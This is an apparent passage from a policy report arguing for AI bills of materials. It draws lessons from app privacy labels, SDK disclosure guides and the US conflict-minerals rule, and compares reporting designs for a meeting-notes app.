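1. *Record.* The developer writes down how long it keeps transcripts, who can read them and whether it trains on them.
2. *Pass on.* The developer gives this information to the app maker.
3. *Publish.* The app maker puts it where the firm can find it.
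4. *Correct.* Someone with the power to demand changes looks for errors and acts on them.

Training data needs the same kind of chain, but longer, because the summariser's parent model may have its own parent. CycloneDX and SPDX define where each fact goes in a file, but a file format can't make anyone do any of these four things.

Two older sets of rules show what happens when some of the links are missing. App stores require app makers to report what other companies' code in their apps does with user data, which is close to the problem of user input data. A US rule requires manufacturers to report where certain metals came from, which is more like the problem of training data.

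### Phone apps and the kits inside them

Most phone apps contain software development kits (SDKs), packages of code from other companies that handle jobs such as advertising, analytics or payments. A kit can send data about the app's users directly to the kit's maker. In December 2020 Apple introduced privacy labels, which list the data an app collects and why. Google followed in 2022 with a "data safety" form for Android apps. In both, app makers have to cover the kits as well as their own code.

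Apple told app makers to publish privacy labels, but didn't tell the makers of software development kits to record any information or pass it on. It also said it hadn't verified the labels.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 5,102 iPhone apps by comparing the data each app sent over the internet with its privacy label. It found errors in 3,423 of the labels (67%), nearly all of which left out some data and the purpose of collecting it. The rate for all iPhone apps was probably lower, because the researchers had picked apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies.

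App makers often had no reliable guide to filling in the label. Some kit makers publish one, but when the researchers checked 18 of these guides, 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. An analytics kit called Flurry collected precise locations from 76 of the apps, but its guide had no instruction to declare location.

A larger study two years later, *Measuring Compliance Implications of Third-party Libraries’ Privacy Label Disclosure Guidelines* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), looked at 305 leading kits and found that only 107 had a guide. Of those guides, 47 were inaccurate. One kit maker, CleverTap, told app makers that a particular setting would stop its kit from collecting users' email addresses, but the kit still collected them. The researchers found nine apps whose makers had used the setting to protect their users, and eight of those apps had incorrect labels.

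Most of the errors in the guides concerned data collection that an app maker could switch on or off. The guides were wrong in 158 of 322 statements about this optional collection (49%), compared with 23 of the 1,754 other statements (1.3%). Disclosures for AI services may have similar errors, because training and retention often depend on the type of account and its settings. The guides also went out of date. More than a third were over a year old, and kit makers had released an average of 19 new versions since they last revised their guides.

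Google's form had similar problems. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found that some developers wrongly believed they didn't have to declare what kits collected. One explained that its app gathered analytics only through Google's Firebase kit: "Hence, we chose that we do not collect data." When the researchers compared developers' forms with the developers' emails, 42% were inconsistent about data sharing. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 apps and found that 37% reported sharing no data with third parties, although their privacy policies indicated otherwise. A study of nearly 5,000 Android apps, which *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites, found that 81% misrepresented their data practices.

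Some of this comes from the wording of the form. Google lets developers leave out "service providers", which process data only on the developer's behalf. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) gives the example of MX Player, a video app whose privacy policy describes analytics and advertising partners. If its maker classes all of them as service providers, the app's page can still show "No data shared with third parties". Google's guidance rules out this classification for partners that combine data from many customers to build advertising profiles. An AI form with the same exception for service providers would let the maker of the meeting-notes app write "not shared" while sending every transcript to another company. A better form would ask who receives the data, whatever their legal role.

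### Did privacy manifests help?

In 2023, Apple introduced privacy manifests, machine-readable files in which the maker of a software development kit (SDK) declares what data the SDK collects, so that app makers can use the information in their privacy labels. Apple's *Third-party SDK requirements* page lists SDKs that must come with a manifest, and Apple can reject a new app that includes a listed SDK without one.

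Apple's list includes networking libraries such as Alamofire, but not the advertising networks' kits. Apple's *Privacy manifest files* page tells other kit makers to provide a manifest if their kit collects data about users. But the advertising network AppLovin explains on its *Privacy Manifests* page that Apple exempted unlisted kits in April 2024. The requirement therefore doesn't cover many of the companies whose business depends on collecting data.

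The best evidence from after the change comes from apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. For *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) built a device that operated the headset automatically and used it to test 324 apps for 20 minutes each. In 188 apps (58%), the data the app sent didn't match its privacy policy, label or manifest. Only 84 apps contained a manifest, and 41 of those manifests were wrong. Twenty-three apps declared no tracking in their manifests but sent data to known tracking companies.

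The drop from 67% to 58% doesn't show that manifests worked. The earlier study checked only labels, on iPhone apps that the researchers chose because they seemed likely to have problems. The later one checked three kinds of document for headset apps, and its figure would have been 76% if it had excluded the 77 apps that sent no data. A fair test would follow the same apps before and after the change, which neither study did. The headset study does show that errors were still very common two years after the requirement began.

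The kits were still the main cause of omissions from privacy policies. Only 9.1% of the omissions involved data that the app maker collected for itself. Xiong's team wrote to 119 developers. Ten replied, and four of them had based their disclosures on the kit makers' documents. Manifests can't correct an app's disclosures if the kit maker's own account is wrong.

Nobody was doing much to correct errors, either. Apple reproduced the team's findings once it had them, so it could presumably have found many of the errors itself. Some discrepancies can be found without running the app. Help Net Security's *Apple privacy labels often don’t match what Chinese smart home apps do* describes a study of 49 apps, 26 of which had labels denying that they collected data for tracking but privacy policies that disclosed kits for monitoring and analytics. A few of those labels may be defensible, since Apple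 defines tracking narrowly, but a reviewer could at least have asked about the mismatch.

In their 2024 study of guides, Xiao and colleagues criticise Apple's manifests for omitting the settings that change what a kit collects. They propose a more detailed disclosure, called a PBOM, that would extend CycloneDX. For each kind of data, a kit maker would state why it is collected, whether collection is compulsory, on by default, or off by default, and which setting changes this. A chat model's developer could use the same fields to record that it trains on transcripts by default and that customers can turn this off. The app maker would then state which setting it had chosen.

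### The conflict-minerals rule

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo profit from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and most electronics contain at least one of these metals. A 2010 US law aimed to reduce this income by making companies disclose where their metals came from. Since 2014, companies covered by the rule have had to file a yearly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. They first ask their suppliers where the metals came from, and they have to investigate further if the answers suggest that the metals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country.

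The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the rule for over a decade. Its last report, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), used a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. It estimated that 63% of companies reached some preliminary conclusion about where their metals came from, up from 49% in 2015, but usually only that the metals might have come from the region. Of the companies that investigated further, 62% couldn't determine whether the metals came from the region. Only 15% could tell whether the metals had financed armed groups, and all of those reported that they hadn't. Each of these figures could be off by up to ten percentage points.

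The companies weren't short of a standard format. About 95% of them surveyed their suppliers, and 93% of those used the same template. This is the strongest evidence that agreeing on a form isn't enough. The trouble lay in getting suppliers to fill it in properly:

- About 66% of companies had difficulty with complex supply chains or couldn't get information about specific products. One company may deal with around 1,000 suppliers, and some of those report on everything they sell, including parts the company never bought.
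- About 43% received incomplete or inaccurate answers.
- Of the companies that ran a survey, 42% reported that some suppliers hadn't replied. Some distributors argued that they didn't have to because they weren't the manufacturer.

Smelters and refiners, which buy ore and turn it into metal, are best placed to know where the ore came from. GAO calls them a "choke point" because there are so few. But some smelters argue that they needn't take part in audits, since the rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers. They also regard their sources as commercially sensitive. Some audit programmes therefore tell manufacturers only that a smelter has "high-risk" sources, or give them a single list of source countries covering all the smelters in the programme.

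Enforcement has been weak too. In 2023, some people in the industry told GAO that companies might be filing incomplete reports, or none, because they didn't expect the SEC to act. Companies still had to file reports for 2025 by June 1, 2026, but the SEC continues to waive enforcement of some of the rule's due-diligence provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

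The rule hasn't reduced violence in eastern Congo, and GAO found that it was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other metals, so armed groups may have turned to it. This finding concerns the effects of disclosure rather than companies' ability to report, but an AI standard could have a similar side effect. If documented models meant more paperwork than undocumented ones, some app makers would switch to undocumented models.

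Foundation models also have a choke point, since a few large developers supply many apps. The supply chain for user input data is much shorter than the one for tin. The maker of the meeting-notes app has an account with the chat model's developer, which knows how it handles transcripts. Training data is harder to trace, because it comes from many sources and the developer may never have recorded all of them. But the EU and California already place duties on developers, whereas the minerals rule mostly left out the smelters.

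### Which should come first, the list or the demand?

Friedman and Leiserson, whose shorter list of AIBOM fields appeared earlier, consider two ways to get companies to adopt AIBOMs. One is to agree on the minimum elements first. A non-profit would bring together model developers, app makers, cloud providers and customers to list them. Their sample legislation gives an official 540 days to complete the list and another 180 days to require AIBOMs in contracts, about two years in total. Companies may see the work as an "academic exercise" and not take part, because no customer is asking for the result.

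In the other route, a government or large customer would require vendors to know what is in their AI products and answer questions about it, but not to hand over a file. The payment-card industry already has a similar rule requiring companies to keep an inventory of the third-party software in their custom programs. With an inventory, a vendor could check whether a newly discovered dataset problem affected its product. A European customer could ask whether a model had learned from data collected in places without privacy laws, and accept a certificate instead of the full details.

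This could begin immediately, but customers would have to take the vendor's word that its inventory existed and was good enough. They would also have to question each vendor separately whenever a new problem arose, much as they did with Log4j. Friedman and Leiserson think that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would reduce the risk of relying on the vendor's word.

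A government could require AI bills of materials by a fixed date, before anyone has agreed on what they should contain. Friedman and Leiserson warn that customers would then ask for different things, vendors would have to present the same data in several ways, and the industry might oppose the requirement altogether.

They propose combining the two routes. Vendors would start keeping inventories now while the working group writes the list, and their experience would shape the list. Governments would commit to a timetable for making AIBOMs compulsory. The big advantage of a finished file over answers to questions is that a customer can easily see whether it exists and has the right fields. If the file is missing or lacks those fields, the vendor has plainly broken its contract.

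This order makes sense for security, and the sample contract language covers more than the short list of fields. It requires an inventory of "services" as well as models and datasets, which would include the hosted chat model. But the duty falls on the vendor, roughly as Apple left it with app makers in 2020. An app maker could keep an honest inventory that was full of unknowns. Friedman and Leiserson think vendors should be reluctant to use components without basic information about their origin, but the biggest developers often refuse to provide it. The minerals rule had both a common template and a legal demand, and most companies still couldn't find the answer. A standard for AI would probably need to bind upstream developers too.

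### Objections to a reporting duty

Small app makers have no bargaining power, and the conflict-minerals reports suggest that much bigger companies struggle as well. This is a good argument against making each app maker negotiate for the facts. It's a much weaker argument against requiring model developers to disclose them, because a developer could publish one record for all its customers. Public criticism can also get suppliers to act when they ignore small customers. Of the 39 kit makers that Xiao, Zhang and colleagues contacted about their guides, 22 replied and ten began making corrections.

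*The costs fall on the wrong companies.* The chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump asking him to end, waive or at least revise the minerals rule. They cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. That would be about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The maker of the meeting-notes app has two upstream developers to ask instead of 1,000 suppliers, so its costs should be far lower. Still, a three-person company could find even a modest form burdensome, and it would have to update the form whenever a developer changed its terms. Developers could take on most of this work by publishing records that app makers' tools can import.

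Some people act on privacy labels, although many don't read them and some who do misunderstand them. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), a study of Apple's labels, cites research in which most users found the labels helpful, and other research in which demand for an app fell when its label disclosed that it collected sensitive data. That gives app makers a reason to leave things out. An AI standard also depends less on ordinary users. If a law firm's IT department reads the bill of materials before buying an app, all the firm's lawyers benefit, and a journalist or regulator could search thousands of bills for companies that train on transcripts.

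The experience with phones suggests a serious risk that companies will give blanket answers, such as writing "withheld" everywhere, although phone disclosures usually declared too much. A policy that covers everything protects the company but gives readers almost no information. In the 70-app Android study, 11% of the forms declared every type of data or gave nearly every possible purpose for most types. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (2024) found that the privacy policies of 96 out of 109 kits claimed more data than the kits needed, while 40 of the kits collected data that their policies didn't mention.

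A standard could limit withholding by specifying which fields may be marked "withheld". Trade secrecy is a poor reason for a developer to withhold whether it trains on customers' transcripts or how many days it keeps them, so the standard could require answers in those fields. Where secrecy is justified, an auditor could review the details in confidence, although customers may then learn little, as with the smelter audits.

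An SBOM can help attackers by showing them which outdated libraries a product contains. For AI, the most sensitive entry may be the summariser's parent model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and practise attacks on it before trying them on the app. However, a determined attacker can often identify the parent anyway by comparing weights, for example when the app stores the model on the user's laptop. The app maker could give the detailed component list only to customers and regulators. The entries on user input data can be public, since knowing that a company keeps transcripts for 30 days doesn't help anyone break in.

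### Three designs for the meeting-notes app

Suppose the law-firm user sends the same letter to the app maker under three different sets of rules.

With a *voluntary format*, the app maker can choose whether to publish an AIBOM and can leave any field blank. The G7 list works this way now.

If only app makers have a duty to report, each one must publish an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and announce changes. It can write "unknown" for facts it can't find out, but it can't write "withheld" about its own use of customers' data.

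With *linked duties*, each upstream developer must also publish a machine-readable record of its model and service, and tell customers when anything in it changes. The app maker links to those records and adds its own entries. A regulator can order either company to correct what it wrote.

| The user's question | Voluntary format | Duty on app makers alone | Linked duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company's model receives my transcripts, and does that company pass them on? | If the app maker chooses to answer | The company, yes; anyone further along only if its terms name them | Yes |
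| How long does it keep them, and can its staff read them? | If the app maker chooses | Only what the developer's terms cover | Yes |
| Does it train on them? Do you? | If the app maker chooses | Yes for the app maker; the developer's terms for the rest | Yes, for the app maker's type of account |
| What data did the developer train the chat model on? | Probably not | Only what the developer already publishes | As much as the law makes the developer disclose |
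| Which model is the summariser built from, and what was in its training data? | If the app maker chooses | The model, yes; its data only if the model card covers it | The model, yes; its data if the duty reaches its developer |
| What did you fine-tune the summariser on? | Could be "withheld" | Yes | Yes |
| How will I find out if you switch models? | No promise | From the app maker's announcement | The same, plus changes the developer makes behind an existing name |

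All of this assumes that the companies answer honestly.

A reporting duty on app makers alone would work better than the history of phone labels might suggest. The app maker would have to reveal whether it had fine-tuned the summariser on other customers' meetings, which it knows but currently withholds. It would also have to name the company that receives the transcripts, which European business customers can already find out but many other users can't. The duty would add very little about training data, because the app maker would only copy what the model's developers had already published.

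Linked duties would help most with the details of data retention and with changes to the model behind an existing name, as when Google redirected the March version of Gemini. If the developer had to update its own record, a program could detect the change and alert the law firm the same day.

Separate records would also make it clearer who is responsible for an error. The app makers that relied on CleverTap's setting published false labels under their own names, although the mistake was CleverTap's. With separate records, a false statement about how long the chat model's developer keeps transcripts would be in the developer's record, and the regulator could go straight to the developer.

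The summariser's parent model is the hardest case for linked duties. Its developer may be a university group that has moved on to other work, or a company in a country where the duty doesn't apply. It may also have kept no list of the training data. The app maker would still have to write "unknown", and the law firm would have to decide whether to use a summariser with that gap in its record.
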